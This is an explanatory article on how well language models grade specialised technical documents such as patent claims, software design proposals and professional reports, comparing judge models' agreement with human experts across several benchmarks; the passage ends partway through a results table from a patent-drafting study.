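# How reliable language models are as graders of specialised technical documents

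## How a language model grades a document, and how its grades are checked

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Since about 2023, developers have used these models to grade writing as well as produce it, and most of what the models grade is the output of other models. A developer gives the model a document, a *rubric* (written instructions on what to look for) and a format for the answer, and the model returns a score or a verdict. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and *judge* here always means a language model.

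People use language models as graders mostly because human grading is slow and expensive. The older automatic measures were poor substitutes for it. ROUGE, for years the default measure for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, so a good text that uses different words scores badly. An early test, *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023), found that ChatGPT was cheaper and more reproducible than human graders, and that its scores were in some cases closer to human scores than those of existing measures.

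That test used summaries, and most of the early evidence comes from similar material, namely news summaries and chatbot answers. *Technical documents*, such as patents, software specifications, engineering reports and design diagrams, are different because their value depends on exact terms and on how the parts fit together. A draft can read well and still get both wrong. Researchers disagree about how far to trust judges with these documents. Some think judges now match experts, meaning people qualified in the document's field. Others think judges miss things that experts notice, or that the outcome depends mainly on the rubric and the evidence the judge receives.

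### A patent claim as an example

A patent claim is a numbered sentence that sets the limits of the patent's legal protection. *Towards Better Evaluation for Generated Patent Claims* (Jiang, Scherz and Goetz, 2025) prints the opening of a claim for a mobile communications device. The opening names seven *components*: the device itself, a communication subsystem, a network, a microprocessor, a memory, a "local common address database" and a number of applications. It also states the *relations*, or links, between them. The table lists these relations in plain words, next to a version of the claim with one relation changed.

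| Relation | Original claim | Altered claim |
|---|---|---|
| Subsystem and network | the subsystem communicates with the network | same |
| Microprocessor and subsystem | the two have a working connection | same |
| Microprocessor and memory | the two have a working connection | same |
| Database and applications | the applications can all reach the database | same |
| Where the applications run | on the device | on the network |

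The altered claim is grammatical and still names all seven components in the same terms, but it describes a different invention. In the original, a phone holds one address book that its own applications share. In the altered version, the phone's address book is open to programs running elsewhere. The original claim, as far as the printed part shows, would cover phones that share contacts only among their own applications, but the altered one would not.

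Jiang and colleagues do not name the patent, but their wording closely matches an application in the European Patent Office's *Architecture Optimized for Application Data Sharing Within a Mobile Communications Device* (2018). The abstract explains why the link matters. When one source on the phone requests an address and the phone's database has no match, the phone queries a remote database on a server and stores an acceptable match locally. It can then supply that match to a second source that has not queried the server. The applicant wanted to protect this sharing inside the phone.

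Patent examiners have rules about such links. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) publishes the Manual of Patent Examining Procedure (MPEP) for its examiners. One section, *Subject Matter Which the Inventor or a Joint Inventor Regards* (2022), lets an examiner reject a claim as indefinite if it "fails to interrelate essential elements" of the invention as the applicant defined it. However, the same section cites two appeal decisions from 1965 under which the elements of a claim need not depend on each other or work at the same time. Another section, *Anticipation* (2017), deals with whether an earlier document already discloses what a claim covers. The earlier document must show the elements arranged as the claim requires, but it may use other words for them.

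So a judge of patent claims has to tolerate changed words and catch changed links, which is close to the opposite of what ROUGE does. It also has to be selective about which changed words it tolerates. Jiang and colleagues compare an original claim with a candidate claim. The original has a subsystem "for communicating with" a network, and the candidate has one "configured to facilitate communication with" it, which makes little difference to the claim. The candidate also replaces "microprocessor" with "processor", which looks like a similar change to a news reader but makes the claim cover more machines.

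### Three ways to ask for a grade

A developer can ask the model for a score on a scale, for instance from 1 to 5 for how accurately a claim links its features. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, call this single answer grading. It needs only one call to the model per document. They also found that a single score may not separate two texts of similar quality, and that scores are likely to shift if the developer changes the judge model.

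The alternative is to show the judge two texts and ask which is better, allowing ties. Jiang and colleagues' Patent-CE dataset uses this format, with 1,228 comparisons in which patent experts marked one of two claims as better, or the two as equal, on each of five criteria. Comparison suits fine differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. Comparing every pair among 16 summaries of an article takes 120 calls, or 12,000 for a hundred articles, while scoring each summary separately would take 1,600.

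When a model compares two texts, their order may sway its verdict, an error that cannot arise when it scores a single text. Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of very similar answers and asked each judge twice, reversing the order the second time. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, gave the same verdict in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 23.8%. The test was hard, since people could not always tell the answers apart either. Zheng and colleagues' remedy was to ask in both orders and record a win only when the two verdicts agreed. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), a later model, GPT-4.1, agreed well with people on clear winners but called only 4.25% of single-question contests a tie. As a result, it chose the opposite winner from people 1,102 times, against 817 for a method that checked each answer for a list of facts.

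The third format breaks the rubric into separate criteria, and the judge gives a verdict on each, often just pass or fail. For the mobile-device claim, the criteria might be that the claim names a memory, that the microprocessor is connected to it, and that the applications run on the device. The developer then counts the passes, perhaps giving some criteria more weight. The separate verdicts show where a document failed, which a single score of 3 out of 5 does not. But the result also depends on which criteria the rubric's author chose. The altered claim would get full marks if the rubric only listed the seven components, and would lose a mark only if a criterion covered where the applications run.

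Any of these formats can include a *reference*, a model answer for the judge to compare with. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of adding one on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6. When it solved the problem separately, without seeing the answers, and its solution was added to the grading prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3. GPT-4 could solve the problems, but seeing the wrong answers had misled it.

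However, a reference changes what the grade measures. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023; NLG is natural language generation) points out that when human graders score a summary by its likeness to a reference, word-overlap measures such as ROUGE will agree with them almost automatically, because they also compare the summary with the reference. Some documents also have no reference. Jiang and colleagues supplied one for every patent claim, but note that real patent examiners work without one, judging each claim on its merits and against earlier inventions.

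### G-Eval, step by step

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) set out a fixed procedure for scoring on a scale, which later studies, including the patent study, adopted. The procedure was developed on news summaries and chatbot dialogue, and it needs no reference text. It works as follows.

1. The developer writes a short task description and one criterion. For coherence, the judge learns that it will see a summary of a news article, that it should rate the summary from 1 to 5, and that a coherent summary builds "from sentence to sentence" into an organised whole.
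2. The developer adds the line "Evaluation Steps:" and lets the model continue. The model writes its own instructions: read the article and find its main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, then assign a score.
3. The developer joins the description, the criterion and those steps to the article and the summary, and ends the prompt with a form that has one blank, the score.
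4. The final grade is not the number in the blank. It is an average over all the numbers the model might have put there, each weighted by its probability.

The last step answers two faults that Liu and colleagues saw in plain scoring. On some tasks one number, such as 3 on a five-point scale, crowds out the rest. And models return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many documents tie. A language model does not produce a single next word, however. It assigns a probability to every possible one, and those probabilities carry finer information than the winning digit. The formula is

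score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

where p(4), for example, is the probability the model gives to the score 4. Suppose that for some summary the probabilities are 0.2 for a 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5. The grade is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1. A second summary with 0.3 on the 3, 0.5 on the 4 and 0.2 on the 5 gets 0.9 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.9. Plain scoring would most likely have put a 4 on both.

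OpenAI did not reveal GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by running each prompt 20 times with the randomness turned up and counting the answers. Four 3s, ten 4s and six 5s would give the probabilities in the first example. Each grade takes 20 answers with this method, and the estimates are coarse because each probability can only be a multiple of 0.05.

The example summary in Liu and colleagues' diagram of the method contains an altered relation. In the original article, Paul Merson, a football pundit, resumed a quarrel with the player Andros Townsend after Townsend came on late in a match. In the summary, Merson comes on instead, though the match, the opponent and the seven minutes remaining are all correct. G-Eval gives the summary 2.59 out of 5, but that score is for coherence, not factual accuracy. For factual errors, the paper's appendix has a separate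 prompt with no scale. The model answers whether the summary contains a factual inconsistency, which makes the result a verdict on one criterion.

### SummEval and rank correlation

To find out whether G-Eval's grades were any good, Liu and colleagues needed texts that people had already graded. Their main source was SummEval, a dataset that Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, built from 100 articles of the CNN/DailyMail news collection. Sixteen summarising programs had each summarised every article, which gives 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five paid online workers scored each one from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

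- Coherence: whether the sentences together form a well-organised account of the topic.
- Consistency: whether the summary states only what follows from the article.
- Fluency: whether the individual sentences are free of errors in grammar and formatting.
- Relevance: whether the summary picks out the important content and leaves out the rest.

The three experts had written about automatic summarisation, two in academic papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. At first they agreed poorly, with a coefficient of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. Fabbri and colleagues then had them review the scores that differed widely, this time seeing the other experts' scores, and the coefficient rose to 0.71. Some of that rise may have come from experts simply moving towards one another's scores, a risk the paper acknowledges. The online workers' average scores had almost no correlation with the experts',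 and later studies generally use only the experts' scores.

The usual test of a judge on this dataset is *rank correlation*, which measures how far two graders put documents in the same order. It comes in two common versions. Spearman's rho works with the difference d between the two ranks of each document. For n documents without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Kendall's tau is the number of document pairs that two graders order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau and Spearman's rho both run from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). If an expert ranks five documents from first to fifth, a judge that swaps only the top two gets a rho of 0.9 and a tau of 0.8. A judge that moves the expert's favourite to last place and keeps the others in order gets a rho of 0 and a tau of 0.2. Rho falls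 further in the second case because it squares the differences in rank, which gives one large misplacement more weight.

Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that G-Eval, with GPT-4 as the judge, reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the human scores. The best earlier measure, a trained model named UniEval, reached 0.474, and the simplest form of ROUGE reached 0.192. The 0.514 does not match the separate correlations in the paper's table, which are 0.582 for coherence, 0.507 for consistency, 0.506 for fluency and 0.547 for relevance and average 0.536, but G-Eval leads on either figure. Its average Kendall's tau was 0.418, a record in 2023. Leaving ties aside, this means that it ordered about 71 of every 100 pairs of summaries as people had. When Jiang and colleagues tested the same procedure on patent claims, its Spearman correlation with patent experts' judgements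 of overall quality was only 0.310.

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure to see what each one contributed. The average, recomputed from the four dimensions, falls from 0.536 to 0.519 without the probability weighting and to 0.520 without the self-written steps. It falls to 0.465 when GPT-4 gets only a request for a score, with no description, criteria or steps. On this evidence, the written criteria matter more than the probability weighting. Kendall's tau, however, rises from 0.418 to 0.446 in the printed averages when the weighting is removed. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which are common with whole-number scores and count neither for nor against the judge. Tau alone would therefore give a misleading picture of the weighting's effect.

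The correlation also depends on the level at which a study computes it. Liu and colleagues worked with single summaries. Fabbri and colleagues first averaged the scores of each summarising program and then compared the order of the programs, which gives a *system-level correlation*. Averaging removes much of the noise, so system-level correlations tend to be higher. For ROUGE on consistency, Kendall's tau was 0.53 at the level of programs and 0.13 at the level of summaries. (Fabbri and colleagues also gave ROUGE eleven reference summaries per article, which may explain part of the gap.) A system-level correlation is useful to a developer choosing between two summarising programs, but of very little use to a patent attorney judging the grade on one particular claim.

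Correlations are also less reliable when nearly every summary scores at the top of the scale, because a few flawed summaries then determine the result. Most of the programs in SummEval averaged above 4.8 out of 5 for consistency. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) computed ChatGPT's correlation with the human scores separately for each program. On consistency, the correlation ranged from 0.47 for one program to −0.11 for another, which had an expert average of 4.93.

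Researchers still use SummEval. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) tested newer judges on the same 1,600 summaries with the same two correlations, but the criteria in its prompts came from ChatGPT. *HypoEval* (2025) also used SummEval, along with a second news dataset and two sets of stories.

The four dimensions fit news better than they fit the mobile-device claim. The altered claim is as coherent, fluent and relevant as the original, so it could lose marks only on consistency, and only if the judge has the inventor's description and checks each link in the claim against it. The patent experts in Jiang and colleagues used criteria better suited to catching this error: feature completeness, conceptual clarity, terminology consistency, the correctness of logical linkages, and overall quality. The altered claim would pass on completeness and terminology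 and fail on linkage. "Consistency" in SummEval means agreement with the source, while in the patent study it means using the same term for the same thing throughout.

### Raw agreement, kappa and score bias

When a judge returns a choice or a verdict, the simplest check is *raw agreement*, the share of verdicts on which it matches a human grader. The best-known figure comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing and role-play to coding and mathematics. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six chatbots and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes between pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice in 85% of cases, while two people agreed with each other in 81%.

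Those percentages leave out every tie, including the cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict with the order of the answers. This left 859 of the 1,343 votes that could be compared. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Agreement rose from about 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% when one was far better. Still, the comparison set a pattern that is now usual, in which a judge is measured against the rate at which two humans agree rather than against 100%, because human graders disagree among themselves. For technical documents, that rate is *expert-expert agreement*, which MT-Bench does not supply because its questions were general and its graders mostly students.

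Raw agreement has a well-known flaw, which is that two graders can agree often by luck. Chance alone gives 50% when there are two possible answers and 33% when there are three, if all answers are equally likely, and Zheng and colleagues print these levels beside their results. If one answer is much more common than the other, chance agreement is higher still. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

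To calculate chance agreement, one multiplies the rates at which the two graders give each verdict, then adds up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a judge and an expert each pass or fail 100 patent claims, and they agree on 90. The table shows two ways this can happen.

| | Both pass 90% of claims | Both pass 50% of claims |
|---|---|---|
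| Both pass the claim | 85 | 45 |
| Judge passes, expert fails | 5 | 5 |
| Judge fails, expert passes | 5 | 5 |
| Both fail the claim | 5 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44 | (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80 |

The expert failed ten claims in the left-hand column, of which the judge caught five, and fifty in the right-hand column, of which the judge caught forty-five. If the faults are altered relations like the one in the mobile-device claim, the first judge misses half of them and the second a tenth, yet raw agreement is 90% in both columns. A judge that passed every claim without reading it would also reach 90% agreement with the expert on the left, but its kappa would be exactly 0. The left-hand case is more likely where faults are rare.

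The same subtraction, using the chance levels given by Zheng and colleagues, lowers the MT-Bench figures. GPT-4's agreement with humans goes from 85% to 0.70 without ties, and from 66% to 0.49 with them. Agreement between humans becomes 0.62 without ties and about 0.45 with them. These are not quite Cohen's kappas, which would use each grader's actual rates. GPT-4 keeps its small lead over the human pairs, but "over 80% agreement" suggests much stronger agreement than 0.49 does.

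*Score bias* is the average amount by which a judge scores above or below the experts, and rank correlation cannot detect it. If experts give three engineering reports a 2, a 3 and a 4, and the judge gives them a 3, a 4 and a 5, the order is the same and Spearman's rho is 1, but raw agreement on the exact scores is 0% and the score bias is +1. *HypoEval* reports Pearson's correlation alongside Spearman's to capture agreement with human scores as well as with human rankings. But Pearson's measures only how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, so it would also be 1 here. A developer can still use such a judge to find the better of two drafting programs, provided the bias is the same for both. But a firm that accepts any report scoring 4 or more would accept two of these three reports on the judge's scores, and only one on the experts'.

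## The case that judges now match human experts

Optimists argue that judges should be measured against how often experts agree with each other, and that judges working through expert-written criteria already meet this standard. Whether it is the right standard is a separate dispute. Optimists also expect judges to keep improving as language models do, since the judges are themselves language models.

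This argument depends largely on how specific the criteria are. A judge has to know what a good specification needs before it can say whether one is good, but it only has to read carefully to say whether a review points out that two jobs can block each other, because an expert has already decided that the point matters. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The team wrote each paper's rubric with one of its authors, and kept splitting the requirements until, by their estimate, an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 criteria. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compares the judge's remaining task to textual entailment, a standard exercise in which a program decides whether one text follows from another.

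### Software design proposals

For technical documents, the best evidence for this view comes from software specifications. Before a large open-source project makes a major change, a contributor writes a design proposal, often called a Request for Comments, and the project's maintainers criticise it in public until they accept or reject it. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 58 accepted proposals from seven projects, including Linux, Python and Kubernetes, a system that runs software across clusters of machines.

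An AI agent receives the first version of a proposal, the project's code from the same date, and the project's earlier proposals. It has no internet access and never sees the maintainers' discussion. It lists the proposal's deficiencies and suggests a revision for each, and its score depends on how much of the maintainers' criticism it recovers.

One of the Kubernetes proposals concerned programs that run as a group of processes and make progress only when the whole group is running. Suppose two such groups need four graphics processors each, and the cluster has only four. If the scheduler places one process at a time, each group can end up holding two processors while it waits for two more, and neither ever runs. The proposal was meant to prevent this deadlock, but its scheduler still placed processes one at a time and held each one's processor until the rest of the group had a place, so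 the deadlock could still happen. This was an error in a relation, because the fault was in how the scheduler, the groups and the processors worked together.

The criteria came from the maintainers' discussions. The average discussion had 94 comments from 15 reviewers, and the average reviewer had 4.3 years on the project and 559 earlier contributions to its main code. Three language models each drafted criteria from the discussion, and a further step merged and edited the drafts. Two graduate-level researchers then compared all 1,709 criteria with the discussions and changed or removed 412. The final rubrics have 1,726 criteria, 904 on deficiencies and 822 on revisions. They therefore contain the maintainers' technical judgement, mostly in wording written by models.

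Three judges grade each agent's list: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They see the rubric and the list, but not the proposal or the code. Each judge grades every criterion three times, which gives nine verdicts per criterion. A verdict counts as +1 if the list satisfies the criterion, −1 if it contradicts the criterion, and 0 if it contains nothing relevant or only comes close to satisfying it. The criterion's score is the median of the nine, so an agent needs at least five "satisfied" verdicts to earn credit.

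The verdicts can reflect fine distinctions. In the Kubernetes task, Claude Opus 5.5, working as the agent, proposed removing a setting that let each application choose how long its group would wait for processors. The agent received credit in all nine verdicts for this revision, which the maintainers had also reached. A separate criterion was whether it had noticed that the setting was hard to tune and let one job hog resources that others needed. It received no credit for that in any verdict, because it had objected only that the setting was poorly defined.

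Each criterion also has a weight from 1 to 3, which three models chose by majority and researchers checked. The four criteria in the rubric's branch on waiting times had weights of 2, 2, 2 and 3. The agent satisfied the first and the last, so the branch scored (2 + 3) / 9 = 0.56. The branch scores combine in the same way to give a score for the whole task.

### How the judges compared with two human reviewers

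To check the judges, Hamblin and colleagues took two tasks from each project and two agents' lists for each task. Two human reviewers independently graded these 28 lists, using the same rubric as the judges and without seeing the judges' verdicts. Each reviewer gave 852 verdicts of "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The panel's verdict in the table is the majority of the nine model verdicts.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
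|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 and reviewer 2 | 89.6% | 0.75 |
| Single judge and a reviewer, on average | 89.9% | 0.74 |
| Single judge and reviewer 1 | 91.3% | 0.77 |
| Single judge and reviewer 2 | 88.5% | 0.72 |
| Panel and reviewer 1 | 92.4% | 0.80 |
| Panel and reviewer 2 | 89.7% | 0.74 |
| Panel and both reviewers, on the 763 criteria where they agreed | 95.8% | 0.89 |

A single judge therefore agreed with a reviewer as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. The kappas matter here because most verdicts were negative, so a judge that refused credit every time would still have agreed with the first reviewer on 72% of criteria and the second on 68%.

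Taking the panel's majority verdict raised agreement with each reviewer by about one percentage point. Voting removes errors that one run makes and the others do not, and there were few of these. Across all 23 agents, the nine verdicts were unanimous on 86% of criteria, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.84. Hamblin and colleagues point out that this consistency does not establish accuracy, because separate runs can make the same errors.

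The judges did share a tendency to be strict. The panel gave credit on 22.4% of criteria, while the two reviewers gave it on 27.7% and 32.3%. On the criteria where the reviewers agreed, the panel differed from them 32 times, each time withholding credit that both had given. The published rates imply that both reviewers gave credit about 211 times, so the panel withheld it in roughly 15% of those cases. Under the judges' prompt, partial or adjacent coverage earns no credit, and the judges may have applied this rule more literally than the reviewers did. Whatever the reason, the agents' scores are probably lower than these reviewers would have given.

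This affects the ranking of agents less. The panel's task scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the first reviewer's and 0.87 with the second's. The panel ranked the two agents on a task in the same order as the first reviewer on 12 of 14 tasks, and in the same order as the second on 11.

The main weakness of the check is that Hamblin and colleagues do not give the two reviewers' qualifications. The maintainers' knowledge went into the rubric, but no maintainer graded the 28 lists. The check is still useful because it shows that judges can apply the maintainers' criteria about as reliably as two human readers of unknown expertise, but it does not show that judges match the maintainers themselves.

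The scoring rule also leaves out a difficult part of a reviewer's job. An agent gets neither credit nor a penalty for a criticism that the maintainers never made, even though it may be right. Hamblin and colleagues say they cannot reliably grade such criticisms.

The agents' own results suggest that the rubric helps the judges a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the three judges and, at its highest effort setting, also the best of the 23 agents. As a judge, it could recognise the maintainers' points in someone else's list, but when it had to review the proposals itself, it scored 0.447 out of 1, which means it found fewer than half of those points by weight. 35.6% of the criteria were met by none of the agents.

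### Law and finance

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check and does describe its graders' qualifications. The benchmark has 1,100 questions in law and finance and 19,356 criteria. The 182 professionals who wrote them included lawyers with law degrees and finance specialists with a master's degree, a professional charter or at least six years' experience. Legal and financial answers differ from engineering documents, but both depend on exact terms.

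For 101 of the tasks, two experts and three judges graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, marking each criterion as present or absent. If the rubrics were of average length, each grader gave about 3,500 verdicts, four times as many as in SLR-Eval. The kappa between the two experts was 0.589. The average kappa between each judge and the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model.

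The lead of the two better judges is tiny, and it disappears on the study's other measure, *macro-F1*. The F1 score for passes combines the share of a judge's passes that the expert also passed with the share of the expert's passes that the judge also passed. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for fails, so that the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. The experts scored 0.813 against each other and the better judges scored 0.802 and 0.801, so a fair reading is that they tied. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as their judge because it cost less. They also note that both judges and experts had higher macro-F1 scores in their study than in HealthBench, an earlier benchmark of medical conversations.

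Only two models wrote the answers in this check, so it is weak evidence of how the judges would grade answers from other writers. The agreement is also modest. A kappa of 0.6 is well below the 0.75 between the reviewers in SLR-Eval, and the judges were being compared with experts who often disagreed with each other.

### Research ideas

The judges in these two studies had a specific list of points to look for. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested judges without such a list. Their system reads summaries of the AI research literature and proposes new research ideas. To check the judges that scored these ideas, they asked three experts to grade 72 ideas from six systems, with the system names removed. The experts and judges scored each idea on six general qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness.

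Averaged over the six qualities, the experts' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.57 with one another, and the scores from GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts'. With 72 ideas, a difference of 0.02 is far too small to show that the model was a better judge than the experts, but the result supports the claim that it matched them. Liu, Yang and colleagues call the three graders experts but don't describe their qualifications.

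GPT-6 Astra fell short of the experts only on soundness, which was also the quality the experts agreed on least. In this study, an idea is sound if its assumptions are clear, its method suits the problem, and the expected results follow from the proposed mechanism. The shortfall matters for grading engineering reports and patents, where soundness is more important than novelty or importance.

In a further experiment, Liu, Yang and colleagues had a model expand short descriptions of ideas into detailed plans, keeping the central idea and mechanism fixed. The average soundness score of one set rose from 3.79 to 4.08 on a five-point scale, while scores for contribution hardly moved. They conclude that the judges' soundness scores depend mainly on how detailed the description is. Some of the rise may be deserved, because a fuller argument can be sounder and the expansion allowed some extra reading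 of the literature. But a judge that rewards detail could also give a good mark to a long, careful description of a faulty mechanism.

Correlation also does not measure score bias. On a 100-point scale for proposal quality, GPT-6 Astra gave one competing system's ideas an average of 79 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same ideas 68, so at least one of those averages must be wrong.

### Whether stronger models grade better

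Finally, optimists argue that today's failures are temporary. PaperBench offered early support in April 2025. Its builders found that grading one reproduction attempt by hand took tens of hours, so they needed a judge that could read code and experimental results. To test candidate models, they graded attempts at five papers by hand and measured how well each model matched their verdicts.

| Judge | F1 score | Cost per paper |
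|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

The three models at the bottom are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and all three beat GPT-4o. Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini, which scored within 0.01 of o1 for less than a tenth of the price, and they expected later judges to do better. A score of 0.84 doesn't by itself show that a judge matches human experts, because that depends on how closely a second human grader would have agreed with the first.

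InsightPro shows the same trend with 2026 models. Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of its five judges, had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts, compared with 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. The five judges ranked in the same order for agreement with experts as for the quality of the ideas they produced, as one would expect if grading draws on the same abilities as doing the work. In PRBench, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the newest of the three judges and agreed least with the experts.

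ProfBench tested far more judges, and its results suggest that the gains level off. Each of its 80 tasks requires a multi-page report like one a professional might request from a junior colleague in physics, chemistry, finance or consulting. People with doctorates, business degrees or equivalent experience wrote the criteria and graded the answers. Within the Llama family of open models, macro-F1 rose from 45.7 (out of 100) with 1 billion parameters to 73.2 with 8 billion, but only to 77.0 with 405 billion. GPT-5 improved slightly with more reasoning, from 77.0 at the lowest setting to 78.3 at the highest. The best judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79.2.

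The averages combine very different results for physics and chemistry. In physics, macro-F1 rose from 76.2 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 90.2 for GPT-5 at its highest setting. In chemistry, the small Llama scored 69.3 and GPT-5 scored 68.2. If weak reasoning were the main cause of the chemistry errors, GPT-5 should have made fewer. The judges may instead be limited by something a stronger model would not fix, such as information missing from the criteria or mistakes in the human verdicts.

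### Two tests in which experts stayed ahead

ProfBench also reports agreement between experts, and the result is much less favourable to the judges. Wang and colleagues had two more experts in the same field regrade 1,127 answers, each against a single criterion. Fleiss' kappa among the experts was 0.912, which is close to perfect agreement.

Wang and colleagues report macro-F1 rather than kappa for the judges, but when two graders pass about the same share of criteria, kappa is roughly twice the macro-F1 minus one. The rule works for the judges in PRBench. GPT-4.1, for example, has a macro-F1 of 0.802, which converts to a kappa of 0.604, and its actual kappa was 0.605. For the best judge in ProfBench, the rule gives 2 × 0.792 − 1 = 0.58, far below the experts' 0.91, though the comparison is approximate because the experts and the judges graded different samples.

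PRBench and ProfBench both used o4-mini as a judge, and it performed at nearly the same level in each, with a kappa of 0.60 in PRBench and, by the same conversion, about 0.57 in ProfBench. It matched the law and finance experts in PRBench because their agreement with each other was only 0.589, and it fell well short in ProfBench because the experts there agreed almost completely.

The 2025 judges in ProfBench reached 0.58, and the 2026 judges in SLR-Eval reached 0.74. Better models may explain part of this rise, but it can't all be attributed to them because the two studies used different documents, criteria and human graders. The chemistry results are also a reason not to assume that newer models will close the gap in every field.

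*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of real work from 44 occupations, uses no grading criteria. The work includes spreadsheets, slide decks and computer-aided design files. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had made them, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The researchers then trained a model to make the same choices. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

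The gap of five points is small for a grader that costs far less than an hour of an expert's time. It was also measured in 2025, with a judge that had to form an overall preference without a checklist. But Patwardhan and colleagues do not treat the grader as equal to human experts. They call it experimental, do not provide its grades for every task, and still recommend comparison by human experts.

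## The case that judges miss what experts see

Critics of language model judges can accept most of the favourable evidence and still not trust a judge with a patent, because they think judges often miss serious flaws and that good averages conceal these failures. For example, a patent draft might have clear drawings and a thorough description, but a claim that any competitor could easily avoid. A judge that assesses the drawings and description correctly but misses the weak claim will agree with a patent attorney on most points, yet the client will get a patent of little use.

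Those who make this case also expect judges to err in one direction, by scoring too high. An expert compares a document with things outside it, such as the law, earlier inventions or how a machine behaves in practice, while a judge has mainly the text. Language models tend to write fluent, orderly prose with the right vocabulary even where they are wrong. If a judge treats those features as signs of quality, it will overlook errors of substance, and its scores should exceed an expert's by the most on the criteria that require the most expertise.

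### Patent drafts and a patent attorney

Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) at Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories ran the most direct test in *Vibe Patenting*, a study of AI systems that turn a technical report into a complete patent application. They collected more than a hundred drafts based on ten scientific reports in several fields. Most drafts came from OpenAI models, used either in an ordinary chat or as agents, and some came from a human drafter who had worked on hundreds of filed inventions.

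A judge scored every draft from 1 to 10 on five dimensions:

- Prosecution resilience: how well the application would survive a patent examiner's objections, for instance that the invention is obvious.
- Claim strength: whether the claims cover enough to be valuable and are hard for a competitor to design around.
- Disclosure strength: whether the written description supports everything the claims cover, in enough detail for others to make it work.
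- Figure quality: whether the drawings are complete, clear and consistent with the text.
- Filing readiness: whether the whole package could go to the patent office as it stands.

The rubric required the judge to read the whole draft, look at every figure, and find support in the description for each important part of the main claims before giving any score. It also instructed the judge not to infer quality from polish or reward a claim simply for being broad. The judge graded each draft five times, and the researchers averaged the results. Its scores were fairly stable, with a standard deviation mostly below half a point.

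A patent attorney other than the human drafter then scored 22 of the drafts on the same dimensions. Unlike the score bias, the average error in the table does not show whether the judge scored too high or too low.

| Dimension | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Average error | Score bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure quality | 0.825 | 0.693 | 2.61 | +2.61 |
| Disclosure strength | 0.624 | 0.527 | 3.41 | +3.41 |
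| Filing readiness | 0.207 | 0.119 | 1.57 | +1.57 |
| Claim strength | 0.103 | 0.014 | 0.32 | +0.06 |
| Prosecution resilience | 0.042 | 0.082 | 1.58 | +1.58 |
| Overall (mean of the five) | 0.717 | 0.513 | 1.85 | +1.85 |

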